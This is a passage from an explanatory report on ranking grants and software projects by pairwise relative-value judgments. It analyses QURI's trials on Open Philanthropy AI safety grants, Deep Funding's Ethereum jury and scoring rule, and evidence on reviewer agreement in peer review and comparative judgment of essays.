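Chance can't explain so many. If the intervals had correctly described the errors in people's estimates, and the errors had been independent, only about 2% of the pairs would have failed to overlap, or roughly one pair in 45. To produce 19 failures, the errors must have been nearly three times as large on the log scale as the intervals implied. A participant who entered "1 to 10" should have entered something like "0.1 to 90". (This is a rough figure, because a single mistake in a tree can cause several failures at once.)

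Sempere also thought the intervals were too narrow, since many covered only one order of magnitude. He suspected that some participants had given ranges for a grant's expected value while others had given ranges for its possible outcomes. That may explain the narrow intervals, but it doesn't justify the disagreement between the two methods, because a participant estimating an expected value should still get about the same number from both.

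### One participant's twenty comparisons

Sevilla recorded a reason for each of his answers in the extractor. He valued the Oxford grant, which went to a group there called GovAI, at 100 to 1,000 times the Ought grant because "GovAI is doing cool stuff, Ought not so much". He valued the Ought grant at 1 to 50 times the Stanford grant, commenting, "At least Ought is trying".

These are quick impressions, and some of them rest on little evidence. Sevilla marked down the Wilson Center seminars because they no longer seemed to be running, but the grant paid for only two years of them, according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series*, so they may have ended as planned. The Wilson Center received further support in June 2020 and later a grant of $291,214 for a pilot training programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program*. The funder was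 apparently satisfied, but a funder's opinion of its own grant is weak evidence that the seminars did any good.

Sevilla's answers conflicted with one another about as much as they had in the trial on documents. A least-squares fit to the middles of his 20 ranges gives a typical error of a factor of 2.8, compared with the 2.4 Moss found for the documents. With only 12 checks, the 90% confidence interval for the 2.8 is 2.1 to 4.6, so the two figures are compatible. Sempere had defined value much more carefully this time, and the grants were more alike than a wiki stub and Shannon's paper, but neither difference seems to have made Sevilla more consistent.

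His ranges were also too narrow. Seven of the 20 don't contain the fitted ratio, but 90% intervals should miss about two at most. For example, he valued the fellowship at 100 to 1,000 times Ought, and Oxford at 20 to 50 times the fellowship. Together, these estimates put Oxford at about 2,900 to 35,000 times Ought, but his direct estimate was 100 to 1,000 times. So intervals can fail to overlap even when they all come from the extractor and none from the tree.

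The extractor also introduced an error. When an evaluator enters a range, the app stores the mean of the lognormal distribution and uses it to rank the two grants. Sevilla compared Ought with MIRI's retraining programme and wrote that he valued MIRI's potential new hire more than Ought's research. His range for Ought over MIRI was "0.1 to 5". The median of that range is 0.71, which is consistent with his reason, but the mean is 1.43, so the app ranked Ought above MIRI.

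If the app had shown the pair the other way round, the same belief would have been "0.2 to 10", with a mean of 2.9, and MIRI would have ranked higher. Ana and Ben's answers showed the same problem with arithmetic means of ratios. It affects four of Sevilla's 20 answers. In one, he valued the scholarships at "0.01 to 10" times the Oxford grant, which implies about a 70% chance that the Oxford grant was more valuable. But the mean is 2.9, so the app put the scholarships at the top of his list. Sorting by the median would fix this.

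### Which grants came top, and which came last

Most participants gave the bulk of the value to a single grant. Before the discussion, researcher 4 assigned 71% of the total to Oxford and 21.2% to the scholarships, leaving under 8% for the other seven grants combined. Sempere found the general pattern a bit flatter than the 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the effects. Participants widely considered several grants close to worthless.

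Another participant's completed tree is online as *relative value comparisons within clusters public* (2022). The table below converts that tree and Sevilla's comparisons into shares of total value, using each range's midpoint on a log scale.

| Grant | Sevilla's comparisons | The other participant's tree | The same tree with Stanford's range inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 75% | 5.2% | 48% |
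| Scholarships | 12% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| AI fellowship | 11% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| AI Impacts | 2.6% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| MIRI | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Ought | 0.07% | 2.8% | 27% |
| Wilson Center | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Berkeley | 0.03% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Stanford | 0.01% | 89% | 0.8% |

In the tree, the Stanford grant is worth 10 to 100 times as much as Ought's, and therefore 89% of the total. It seems likely that this participant entered the range upside down and meant that Ought's grant was worth 10 to 100 times as much as Stanford's, though they may really have been enthusiastic about the Stanford research. With the range inverted, Oxford comes first with about half the value, and Stanford is close to the bottom, as in Sevilla's list. The tree contains only one comparison involving Stanford, so there is no other to check it against. A slip like this would also help to explain why the Stanford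 grant failed the overlap test so often, though more than one participant would have had to make it.

Even with the correction, the two participants disagree considerably. Ought gets 27% of the value in the tree but less than 0.1% in Sevilla's comparisons. Sevilla valued the fellowship at 100 to 1,000 times the Berkeley grant, while the tree puts it at 0.5 to 5 times.

In Sevilla's comparisons, the five least valuable grants account for less than 0.4% of the total value, though they received $2.32 million, more than half of the money. These values reflect how the grants turned out, so a low value doesn't mean that a grant was a bad decision. But if Sevilla is even roughly right, the total value depended almost entirely on three or four particular grants.

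### Value per dollar

Researcher 4's estimates make the Oxford grant 3.3 times as valuable as the scholarships. Oxford received about 2.7 times as much money, though, so the grant comes out only about 1.2 times as valuable per dollar.

| Grant | Share of value | Cost | Share of value per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 71% | $429,770 | 16.5% |
| Scholarships | 21.2% | about $159,000 | 13.3% |
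| The other seven together | 7.8% | $3,555,000 | 0.2% |

A 1.2-fold advantage is too small to act on. The scholarships' cost is an estimate, and if they had cost less than about $128,000, they would have been the better buy. Evaluator noise matters more than this uncertainty about cost. If researcher 4's ratio had a typical error of a factor of 2.4, like most people's single answers in the first trial, there would be about a 40% chance that the scholarships gave more value per dollar.

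Noise in one ratio could not plausibly reverse the gap between these two grants and the rest. Per dollar, the Oxford grant was worth about 75 times as much as the other seven on average.

Sevilla's comparisons imply that the fellowship was about 4 times as valuable as the AI Impacts grant. But the fellowship cost more than 11 times as much, so by these estimates the AI Impacts grant was 2.8 times as valuable per dollar.

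### How much did the discussion change?

After the discussion, Sempere found the participants' estimates "fairly concordant" because their intervals overlapped. For the Oxford grant, the six final intervals were:

- 0.1 to 1,000
- 48 to 90
- −16 to 54
- 41 to 124
- 23 to 233
- 20 to 180

All six intervals overlap, but only between 48 and 54. One of them, 0.1 to 1,000, would overlap with nearly any estimate, because the nine grants add up to about 100 on this scale. Overlap is a lenient test even for narrower intervals. For example, 1 to 10 overlaps with 9 to 90, although their midpoints are nine times apart.

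The middles of the intervals are more informative. Four participants largely agreed that the Oxford grant deserved most of the points, with middles, calculated on the log scale, between 60 and 73. Another was extremely uncertain, giving an interval of 0.1 to 1,000, whose middle on the same scale is 10. The sixth thought the grant much less valuable and possibly harmful, giving an interval of −16 to 54, whose ordinary midpoint is 19.

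This agreement may have existed before the researchers talked. Researcher 4 had already given Oxford 71 points, and the fourth interval on the list, presumably the same person's, also has a middle of 71. The earlier overlap test does not provide a baseline because it compared one person's answers from two methods, not different people's answers.

Comparing the averages from before and after the discussion doesn't settle the question either, because the participants accidentally gave means before it and medians after it. If "0.1 to 1,000" describes a lognormal distribution, its median is 10 and its mean is about 500, so an evaluator could appear to cut a grant's value fiftyfold without changing their mind. The mean can even lie above the 90% interval, as it does for the scholarships in a set of results from Sempere's code that lists the grants in Sevilla's order. Their mean is about 1.5 million,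 while the top of the interval is about 330,000.

The format changed at the same time, with participants now dividing 100 points among the grants. Most gave Oxford 60 or more, which left at most 40 for the other eight. If one person gives a grant 1 point and another gives it 0.01, they appear to agree that it was nearly worthless, although their ratios to the Oxford grant differ by a factor of 100. A funder can use these points to find the best grant but can learn little from them about the order of the rest.

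### Disagreement about harm

Participants disagreed about how likely the grants were to have done harm. One participant's interval for the Oxford grant ran from −16 to 54, which implies about a 19% chance that the grant was harmful if the estimate follows a bell curve. The other five participants' intervals for that grant were entirely positive.

A reader of the write-up spotted two apparent mistakes in the results for the fellowship. Researcher 3's range was "250 to 320", but their median was 35. The combined distribution's lower end was −73, although no individual's was below −2.4. Mixing the evaluators' distributions should not produce a lower end that low, because practically every evaluator gave less than a 5% chance to values below −2.4.

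A missing minus sign would explain both. The midpoint of −250 to 320 is exactly 35. Mixing a bell curve of that width with the other participants' ranges would give a lower end of about −56 with six participants and −82 with five. The reported −73 lies between the two. If this is right, researcher 3 thought there was about a 42% chance that the fellowship had done harm, a far more serious disagreement than the table showed. The range is still surprisingly wide for a scale of about 100 points.

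### The briefing, the delay and the missing rounds

Sempere's briefing included some of his own opinions of the grants, and he later thought it might have anchored the participants, pulling their estimates towards his. Some participants complained about the opinions and said they had relied mostly on the linked sources, while others found the opinions useful. Sempere was not very worried, because he had written the briefing in good faith and saw nothing wrong with anchoring on something accurate, as forecasters do when they start from a base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past).

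Eli Lifland, who commented on a draft, rejected this argument. He would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and he pointed out that Sempere was bound to think the anchor accurate because the opinions were Sempere's. Lifland is right that this matters, because if six people read the same opinion before answering, their agreement is partly agreement with the organiser. Sempere's suggestion for next time would mostly solve the problem. Participants would read a factual summary and make their estimates, and then they could read a more opinionated summary and adjust.

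The discussion took place about a month after the first estimates. Sempere had put it off, partly because the estimates from the two methods didn't match. By then, participants may have forgotten some of their reasons, and their answers may have changed partly because time had passed.

Not everyone completed every step. Researcher 2 missed the discussion and only read the notes. Researcher 6 used the extractor but not the tree and gave no first best guess, so the results before the discussion cover five people and the final ones cover six. Some participants answered in their own formats, such as medians without ranges. Researcher 5 gave 80% intervals in the final round, which are narrower than 90% intervals for the same belief. With so few people, each gap removes a sizeable part of the data.

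### What the participants thought

One participant was sceptical of pairwise comparison after the trial. They were very surprised by the values calculated from their own answers, and had little feel for how several lognormal ranges would combine. They thought the later agreement came from people using common sense as they moved points between grants, not from the pairwise comparisons. If so, that agreement, the trial's most encouraging result, is evidence for dividing 100 points after a discussion, and the ratio judgments contributed little to it.

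Gooen called the results "clearly mediocre" because the estimates were wildly inconsistent, but he remained optimistic. He saw the trial as a quick prototype, so he expected it to have severe limitations. He learned from its failures that getting good estimates from people is very hard, and concluded that further work was less likely to succeed than he had expected, but also more important. He thought this was the first time most of the group had put numbers on projects like these, and he considered all the numbers questionable, including his own.

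He disagreed with the others mainly because he thought some of their ranges were much too narrow, and the overlap test supports him. He also wanted evaluators to have more facts. For a programme that funded ten people, he would have liked a table of everything they produced, with comments from others in the field. Such a table would address the weakness in Sevilla's reasons, several of which depend on whether a project seemed from outside to have produced anything.

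Gooen also suggested asking participants to predict how valuable a council of judges would find each grant, instead of how valuable they themselves thought it was. The participants' ranges would then have to include their uncertainty about the judges' opinions, so the ranges should be wider, and readers might find the answers more useful.

### What it cost, and when to use it

Sempere estimated that the exercise took 20 to 40 hours in total, including his own time preparing, hosting, following up with participants and writing it up. He estimated 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant and thought practice might reduce this to one hour.

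Sempere expected the evaluation time to grow roughly in proportion to the number of grants, because an organiser could sort them into groups, much as in the tree, and link the groups with little extra work. He guessed that funders in effective altruism made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and calculated that evaluating all of them would take the equivalent of half to two full-time staff, which was less than he had suspected. But the work would be spread over many people, who would lose time switching between tasks and coordinating with each other.

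The method also needs a faster computation before anyone uses it on hundreds of grants. Sempere's code averaged every rising chain of answers. In the results with the odd mean, the scholarships alone had 5,243 chains, which took about an hour and a half to process, while least squares would take a fraction of a second.

At $200 an hour, 40 hours of evaluation would cost $8,000, or about 0.2% of what Open Philanthropy spent on the nine grants, so a funder could justify spending several times as long if that improved the answers. Lifland would have spent the extra time on thorough evaluations of whole organisations and research agendas, which excited him more than extending shallow estimates to every grant.

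Sempere thought the procedures might suit rapid evaluations, grants that nobody had evaluated at all, and finding out where people disagree. For important decisions, he preferred to model explicitly how a grant leads to its effects, as he did in rough form for the Oxford grant. Even if quick pairwise questions turn out to be a poor way to obtain estimates, he added, an evaluator who reached estimates by slower means could still publish them as relative values.

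## What did a larger trial with software projects show?

QURI's trials had only six evaluators each. Deep Funding has collected similar judgments from about fifty people. The scheme divides money among software projects that Ethereum, a public blockchain, depends on. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, came up with the idea.

Owocki (2026), in *Deep Funding*, puts the number of dependencies in the pilot at roughly 40,000, far too many projects for experts to judge them all. Contestants therefore propose weights for the projects, often with the help of AI models, and a jury of experts compares only a sample of pairs. The proposals that best match the jury's answers determine who gets the money. The pilot had $170,000 for the projects, plus prizes for the contestants.

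Each juror sees two projects and is asked, "Has A or B been more valuable to Ethereum's success?", as worded in Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*. After choosing one, the juror enters how many times more valuable it has been, as a number between 1 and 1,024.

In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* (2026), the organisers describe a later round with $350,000 for 98 projects. If go-ethereum, a program for running Ethereum, has a weight of 10%, it is allotted $35,000. Jurors also judge how much of the credit a project deserves for its own work. If the figure for go-ethereum is 80%, it keeps $28,000, and the other $7,000 goes to the software it depends on, divided according to a further set of weights.

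### The scoring rule

Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, the organisers' design paper, specify squared error on the log scale for the contest. They chose Huber loss, which limits the effect of extreme answers, for a prediction market where traders bet on the weights. duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a contestant's account, spells out the contest rule. A proposal's score is the average, over all the judgments, of

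[log(proposed weight of A ÷ proposed weight of B) − log(juror's ratio of A to B)]²

and the lowest score wins. Take a proposal that gives A three times the weight of B. If a juror says A is worth 5 times B, the penalty is 0.26. If the juror says B is worth 5 times A, it is 7.3. A juror who says A is worth 999 times B adds a penalty of 34, as much as 130 jurors who say 5.

This is the same least-squares rule that organisers can use to fit one evaluator's answers, applied to everyone's answers at once. A contestant could therefore do well by fitting a scale to the published judgments, without knowing anything about the software. duemelin did this with 374 judgments of 45 projects. The average penalty was still 4.22, so a typical answer missed even the best common scale by a factor of about 8. Most of QURI's evaluators typically erred by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 in the first trial, but the factor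 of 8 also includes disagreement between jurors, and a few extreme answers inflate it.

Contestants and traders earn money by predicting what the jury will say, whether or not the jury is right. Yeung and colleagues expect the jurors' estimates to be noisy and possibly biased. They suggest concealing who the jurors are, so that traders can't bet on known biases and will trade on a project's actual value instead. That could stop traders from betting on one juror's quirks, but they could still profit from predicting a bias that most Ethereum developers share, which they can expect without knowing who is on the jury.

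### How often two jurors chose the same project

Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors gave 611 judgments. Thirty jurors compared 35 core projects, such as programs for running Ethereum and tools for its developers. The other 21 compared 144 dependencies, general-purpose software that the core projects use. Some pairs came up exactly twice, which allows a simple test of agreement.

| | Core projects | Dependencies |
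|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged exactly twice | 60 | 28 |
| Both jurors chose the same project | 63% | 89% |
| 95% confidence interval | 51% to 74% | 73% to 96% |
| Implied accuracy of each juror | about 75% | about 94% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the result for core projects is barely distinguishable from chance. The difference between the two columns is harder to explain by chance.

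The last row assumes that jurors make mistakes independently and that all pairs are equally hard. If each juror picks the better project with probability p, the probability that two jurors agree, either because both are right or because both are wrong, is p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then implies that p is about 75%.

That 75% is probably too generous. If a quarter of the pairs were obvious to everyone and jurors guessed on the rest, they would again agree about 63% of the time, but each would be right only 63% of the time. Accuracy would be even lower if jurors made the same mistakes. For example, if both choose the more famous project and it is the worse one, their mistake counts as agreement. Some disagreements may not involve a mistake, since jurors can have different ideas of what made Ethereum succeed.

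Agreement on dependencies was high partly because many of the comparisons were easy. Niemerg (2026), who built Verdict, the app that replaced the one used in the trial, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the lists given to maintainers of the core projects mixed vital libraries with testing tools and other software that hardly mattered. Almost anyone in the field would rank a library that keeps the network in agreement above a package that tidies up code. A jury's ability to make such distinctions is of little use to a funder, because the difficult decisions are among projects that everybody takes seriously.

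Niemerg's account covers about 650 comparisons by 45 jurors over roughly nine months. These counts differ slightly from the 611 judgments and 51 jurors above, partly because they cover different periods. Jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project was more valuable, close to the 37% on core projects. The two figures probably share much of their data, so each only weakly confirms the other.

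More jurors per pair would help. If each juror is right 75% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 84% of the time. But Gasquez, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, found that 252 of the 321 different pairs in a set of 407 comparisons had only one juror. A fitted scale can partly make up for this by using indirect comparisons, but those come from the same noisy jurors.

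### Did the jurors exaggerate?

The median multiple that jurors stated was 5. When Niemerg fitted a single scale to all the answers, the median ratio between two projects was 1.8. Niemerg concluded that jurors overestimated differences by a factor of roughly 3, perhaps because they had no reference point for a reasonable multiple.

Disagreement alone could explain much of this gap. Suppose three of four jurors say A is worth 5 times B, and the fourth says B is worth 5 times A. On the log scale, the fourth answer cancels one of the three, which leaves two answers of 5 spread over four jurors. The average is the square root of 5, or about 2.2, even if every juror stated exactly what they believed. The agreement on core projects also implies an accuracy of about three in four.

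The way the app records answers adds to the effect. Jurors first choose the better project and then give a multiple of at least 1, so an error in either direction looks like a large difference. Suppose two projects are equally valuable, and a typical juror's opinion of their ratio is off by a factor of 5. Half the jurors will favour each project, and the median stated multiple will be about 3, even though the jurors haven't inflated their opinions.

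Some exaggeration may remain. To bring the average down from 2.2 to 1.8, the jurors in the first example would have to say 3.2 instead of 5. That is an overstatement by a factor of about 1.5, half of what Niemerg's comparison suggests. Even this could come from the fitting method, since a method that discounts extreme answers can also bring the fitted ratios closer together.

An organiser who mistakes disagreement for exaggeration will correct for it twice, because averaging opposing answers already shrinks the multiple. If three jurors favour one project by a multiple of 5 and a fourth favours its rival by the same multiple, dividing each 5 by 2.8 gives 1.8, and the geometric mean of the four answers is then 1.3. A project worth about twice as much as its rival would get only about a third more money. Before shrinking the jurors' multiples, the organiser should test them on a few pairs with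 known answers, such as how many times more downloads one package has than another.

### How much one juror can change

One juror rated Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum, as 999 times more valuable than Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Once Niemerg combined this answer with the others, Solidity was due roughly 25% of all the money. The juror may not have intended that, and the original app couldn't show jurors how an answer would affect the results.

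The effect of that one answer depends on how many other comparisons involved Solidity. With 650 comparisons of 45 projects, the average project appears in about 29. In a least-squares fit, raising one of 29 answers from 5 to 999 increases a project's value by about 20% relative to the others. If the project appears in only five comparisons, the same change nearly triples its relative value.

Gasquez measured this sensitivity by removing one juror at a time and refitting the scale. One juror, who gave 17 of the 407 answers, used far more extreme multiples than the rest, and removing that juror changed the projects' weights by 33.5% on average. Removing any other juror changed them by at most 5.5%, even though one of them had given 23 answers.

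Even robust fitting produced some weights that the jurors did not find reasonable. In a separate set of notes, *Deep Funding*, Gasquez reports that the pilot used Huber loss and gave about 30% of the weight to a single project, the collection of documents that propose changes to Ethereum. In duemelin's least-squares fit, the same project got 17%. The two fits may not have used exactly the same answers, but Gasquez also found that the choice of formula had a very large effect on what projects received.

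Gasquez found no juror with circular preferences, though some had given multiples that conflicted. The lack of circles is almost no evidence of consistency, because jurors made so few comparisons. A juror can reveal a circle of three projects only by comparing all three pairs, and the median juror made just 12 comparisons among 47 projects. If the app chose pairs at random, the 37 jurors together would have made all three comparisons for only about one set of three projects.

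Because the multiples are so noisy, the organisers considered asking jurors only which project is better. They kept the multiples because they feared that the money would otherwise be spread too evenly, which would reward developers for splitting their work into several projects. If all projects got similar amounts, a team could nearly triple its funding by splitting one project into three. With multiples, jurors can value each piece at a third of the whole.

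### Did more thinking help?

The people designing the scheme disagreed about how long jurors should spend on each pair, with suggestions ranging from five seconds to ten minutes. In practice, jurors spent a median of 2.8 minutes per pair for core projects and 1.3 minutes for dependencies.

Taking longer to decide did not change jurors' answers in any clear way. For core projects, the time a juror took did not correlate with the multiple they gave. For dependencies, slower judgments came with slightly larger multiples overall. But when two jurors judged the same pair of dependencies, the slower one usually gave the smaller multiple and rarely chose a different project from the faster one.

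These data can't show that thinking is useless. The times are the gaps between one answer and the next, so they include typing and interruptions. Jurors also chose how long to take and probably spent longer on pairs they found hard, which would hide any benefit from the extra time. To measure that benefit, an organiser would have to give randomly chosen jurors more time or better information, and include some pairs with known answers.

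### Finding the jurors

Recruiting experts was harder than building the app. In the trial, the organisers drew on a list of people they knew and contacted many of them personally. Niemerg launched Verdict in December 2025, and it was open to anyone with an Ethereum name (a readable label for an account). Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation publicised it. After about three months, it had roughly 50 logins and 20 people who had completed all the questions.

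Slow logins put some people off, but Niemerg thinks the main problem was motivation. Visitors who came because of the publicity mostly looked around and left. Most of the data came from people contacted directly by Devansh Mehta, who ran the programme.

Niemerg rates the answers from guided sessions as the best. In these sessions, Mehta went through the questions with a project's maintainer, in person or on a call. Nearly all the judgments about dependencies came from such sessions, because maintainers needed to talk through what "impact" meant. Niemerg's rating is plausible, but nobody compared the answers with an outside standard, and a guide can influence the person being guided. Mehta also sits on the three-person committee that decides which judgments count, so Mehta may help to produce an answer and then approve it.

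The app's first users also showed which questions to avoid:

- Jurors found it uncomfortable to name the least valuable project, and hard to do without reading the whole list, so Niemerg dropped the question. Naming the most valuable projects worked better.
- Niemerg had hoped that jurors could name a project similar in value to a given one, since close comparisons are the most informative. They found this harder than judging a random pair.
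- Jurors start by picking three top projects out of 98, and then receive seven random ones, which they can swap for others. Some felt anxious about choosing from a list they didn't know well, while others resented not choosing all ten.

Jurors most praised the short factual summaries of each project, and several made comparisons they might otherwise have skipped. Verdict also displayed an AI model's suggested answer, so agreement between its users is weaker evidence than agreement in the trial. For dependencies, Niemerg replaced pairwise comparisons with a table of weights already filled in, and maintainers typically corrected four to seven entries.

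Organisers of a grants panel could copy the summaries and the guided sessions fairly easily, since judging 9 grants takes far fewer people than judging 98 projects. The person guiding the sessions should not help decide which answers count.

### How this differs from judging AI safety grants

Software should be easier to judge in some ways than a seminar on AI policy, which leaves far less to observe. Jurors can see whether people use a project, and a program that runs a large part of the network has plainly done something for it. Jurors are also judging past value, so they don't have to forecast.

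A contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* ranked the 98 projects by their position in the network of dependencies and compared this ranking with the weights derived from the jury. The correlation was −0.13, too close to zero to indicate a relationship in either direction. The jury gave its highest ratings to specifications and to programs for running Ethereum, which other software rarely lists as dependencies. It gave only a moderate rating to one cryptographic library that 26 other projects relied on. Jurors were evidently judging something broader than how much other software depends on a project.

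In another respect, the core projects may be harder to rank than the grants, because they had all already proved useful and the fitted ratios between them were mostly small. QURI's evaluators thought a few of Open Philanthropy's grants were worth hundreds of times as much as others. If that is right, a larger panel might agree on the order of those grants more often than jurors did on the order of core projects, but still disagree widely about the multiples.

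Deep Funding's weights can't represent harm, though harm is rare among these projects. The weights run from 0 to 1 and add up to 1, so the lowest a project can get is 0, meaning it deserves nothing. One of QURI's six evaluators thought the Oxford grant might have done harm, and on Deep Funding's scale that opinion would look the same as thinking the grant was worthless.

Jurors may also have a stake in the result, because the people who know a project best often work on it. Niemerg proposes paying a project only after someone associated with it has completed the evaluation. This would bring in many more informed judges, but all of them would have a reason to favour their own project. If everyone exaggerated equally, much of the bias would cancel out, but if only some did, the projects of honest jurors would lose money to the others. Letting maintainers judge every project except their own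 would weaken the incentive but not remove it, since they could still mark down their closest rivals. A panel on AI safety grants would face the same problem if it recruited people whose organisations had received the grants, and it may be hard to find experts without such ties in a small field.

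## How far can such a ranking be trusted?

Deep Funding's jurors often disagreed with each other, but a ranking can also fail in ways that comparing jurors doesn't reveal. An organiser can test whether an evaluator's answers are consistent with each other, whether the evaluator gets the same values using another method, whether they get the same values on another day, whether different evaluators agree, and whether the values match the truth. QURI has run three of these five tests.

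| Test | What the organiser compares | QURI's trials |
|---|---|---|
| Across questions | An evaluator's direct answer with the one their other ratios imply | Run: most evaluators' typical error was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 |
| Across methods | An evaluator's results from two formats | Run once: 19 of 45 pairs of intervals failed to overlap |
| Across time | An evaluator's answers on two occasions | Not run |
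| Across people | Independent answers from different evaluators | Run: concordance of 0.70 on the research documents |
| Against the truth | The ranking with what the items really achieved | Not run |

The first and last estimates in the grants trial were made a month apart, but comparing them doesn't test whether evaluators' answers are stable over time, because the discussion and the change of format could also have changed the answers.

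Repeating the exercise would show what kind of noise the answers contain. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Level noise comes from judges who are always harsher or more lenient than others. Pattern noise comes from one judge's reaction to a particular item. Occasion noise is the difference between a judge's answers on different days. If two evaluators disagree about a grant in a single session, the organiser can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

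An evaluator can be perfectly consistent within each of two sessions and still produce a different ranking in each. This may happen if they take "value" to mean total value on Monday and counterfactual value on Friday.

### Agreement depends on what is on the list

Researchers usually summarise agreement with a reliability coefficient:

reliability = item variance ÷ (item variance + error variance)

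Item variance measures how widely the items' true values are spread, and error variance measures how far the evaluators' estimates differ from those values. Both are on the log scale here.

Equally accurate evaluators rank items less reliably when the items' values are closer together. For example, if the evaluators' errors have a standard deviation of 2.2 in natural logarithms (a factor of 9) and the items' values have a standard deviation of 5 (a factor of about 150), reliability is 25 ÷ (25 + 4.84), or 0.84. If the values' standard deviation is only 1 (a factor of 2.7), reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 4.84), or 0.17.

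The next table shows how often such evaluators would put two grants in the right order, assuming that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| True ratio between the two grants | One evaluator | Average of six evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 77% | 97% |
| 2 | 59% | 71% |

A panel like this can reliably separate the best grants from the worst but still be little help in choosing between the last grant a funder can afford and the first it can't, because those two are likely to be close in value. If one grant is worth twice as much as another, it would take about 34 such evaluators to rank the pair correctly 90% of the time, and more if the evaluators share some of their errors.

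The coefficient is also easy to inflate. Suppose nine grants have a standard deviation of 1, so that reliability is 0.17. Adding a tenth item worth about a 20,000th of a typical grant raises reliability to 0.67, although the evaluators are no better at ranking the other nine. For the same reason, QURI's concordance of 0.70 gives little idea of how well the same six people would rank fifteen good research proposals. An organiser should report the typical error as a factor next to any reliability coefficient, because adding an item that is easy to rank doesn't automatically reduce that error.

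### When several scientists review the same application

Public research funders have far more data than QURI on how much evaluators agree. But their reviewers score each application on a fixed scale instead of comparing applications in pairs, so their results apply only partly to rankings by relative value.

Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 independent reviewers per application. A panel of six, the size QURI used, would have a reliability of 0.57 to 0.71.

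Two of the funders show the effect of spread very clearly. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam differed from an application's average score by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, while the Kavli Trust's reviewers differed by 1.00. Yet a single Kavli review was the more reliable of the two, at 0.26 against 0.18, because Kavli's scores were spread almost twice as widely. (Kavli had only twelve reviewers, so its figures are less certain.)

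The most discouraging result comes from a study of applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications and found no agreement in either their scores or their written critiques. The reviewers also disagreed about what score a given number of strengths and weaknesses deserved.

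All 25 NIH applications had won funding, some only after revision, so few of them were weak. Reliability near zero is unsurprising when applications differ so little in quality, and reviewers may still be able to recognise a bad proposal. The Norwegian figures, which also cover rejected applications, are low but clearly above zero. But the NIH result is more relevant to a funder choosing among good proposals.

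*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern in reviewers' decisions about individual applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because an application counted as deserving funding only if it scored below 2.0, on a scale where 1.0 is best. Scores of 1.0 and 2.0 therefore counted as a disagreement, while scores of 3.0 and 4.0 counted as agreement. The scores themselves differed more for the poorer applications.

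Evidence from the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants is more encouraging. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement, both between independent reviewers and between their scores and the later consensus score. But it measured agreement by how close the scores were in points. If nearly all the proposals are good, reviewers can give them all high scores and appear to agree without being able to tell which is best.

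The Norwegian data also weaken one argument for comparing grants in pairs. Pairwise comparison removes level noise, since a harsh judge still has to prefer one of the two grants. But when Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's harshness, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from differences in how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, and pairwise comparison doesn't remove those differences.

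Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed problems on which experts differ. Generalists may agree more because they have all missed the same flaw, so their agreement is not a reason to prefer them.

### Comparing essays in schools

Education researchers have used pairwise comparison, which they call comparative judgment, for decades, mostly to grade work that is hard to mark with a fixed scheme. Assessors see two essays, pick the better one, and move on to another pair. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the choices into scores.

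*Comparative judgement in education research* (2023) gives a rule of thumb of ten comparisons per item, or 90 for nine grants. Six evaluators using QURI's app can make up to 126 in total, so a shortage of comparisons probably isn't the method's main weakness.

Kinnear, Jones and Davies describe two widely used measures of reliability in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. Scale separation reliability is the variance of the fitted scores minus their average squared standard error, all divided by that variance. For split-halves reliability, researchers randomly divide the assessors into two groups, fit a separate scale to each group's choices and correlate the two scales. They typically repeat this 100 times and take the median correlation.

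Scale separation reliability tends to be higher than split-halves reliability. Its standard errors measure how precisely the choices determine the scores, but they don't fully account for how the scores would change with different assessors. Split-halves reliability does account for this, but it requires more comparisons. In one example, two groups' scores correlated at 0.90.

Pairwise comparison is highly reliable for exam essays, but the conditions there are good, and it may not be as reliable for grants. Essays in the same exam answer similar questions, and assessors can read each one in full. Someone comparing a fellowship with a seminar series sees only a small part of either.

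Choosing the pairs adaptively can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Adaptive software uses judges' earlier choices to match essays that seem similar in quality, which reduces the number of comparisons needed. But an essay of average quality may win its first few comparisons by luck. The software then matches it with other early winners, some of which were also lucky. If it wins half of those comparisons, the model scores it as the equal of strong essays, and it stays near the top. With random pairs, it would soon be compared with ordinary essays, win half the time and fall back to the middle. Adaptive pairing therefore spreads the scores further apart. Scale separation reliability rises because it treats most of that extra spread as real differences between essays.

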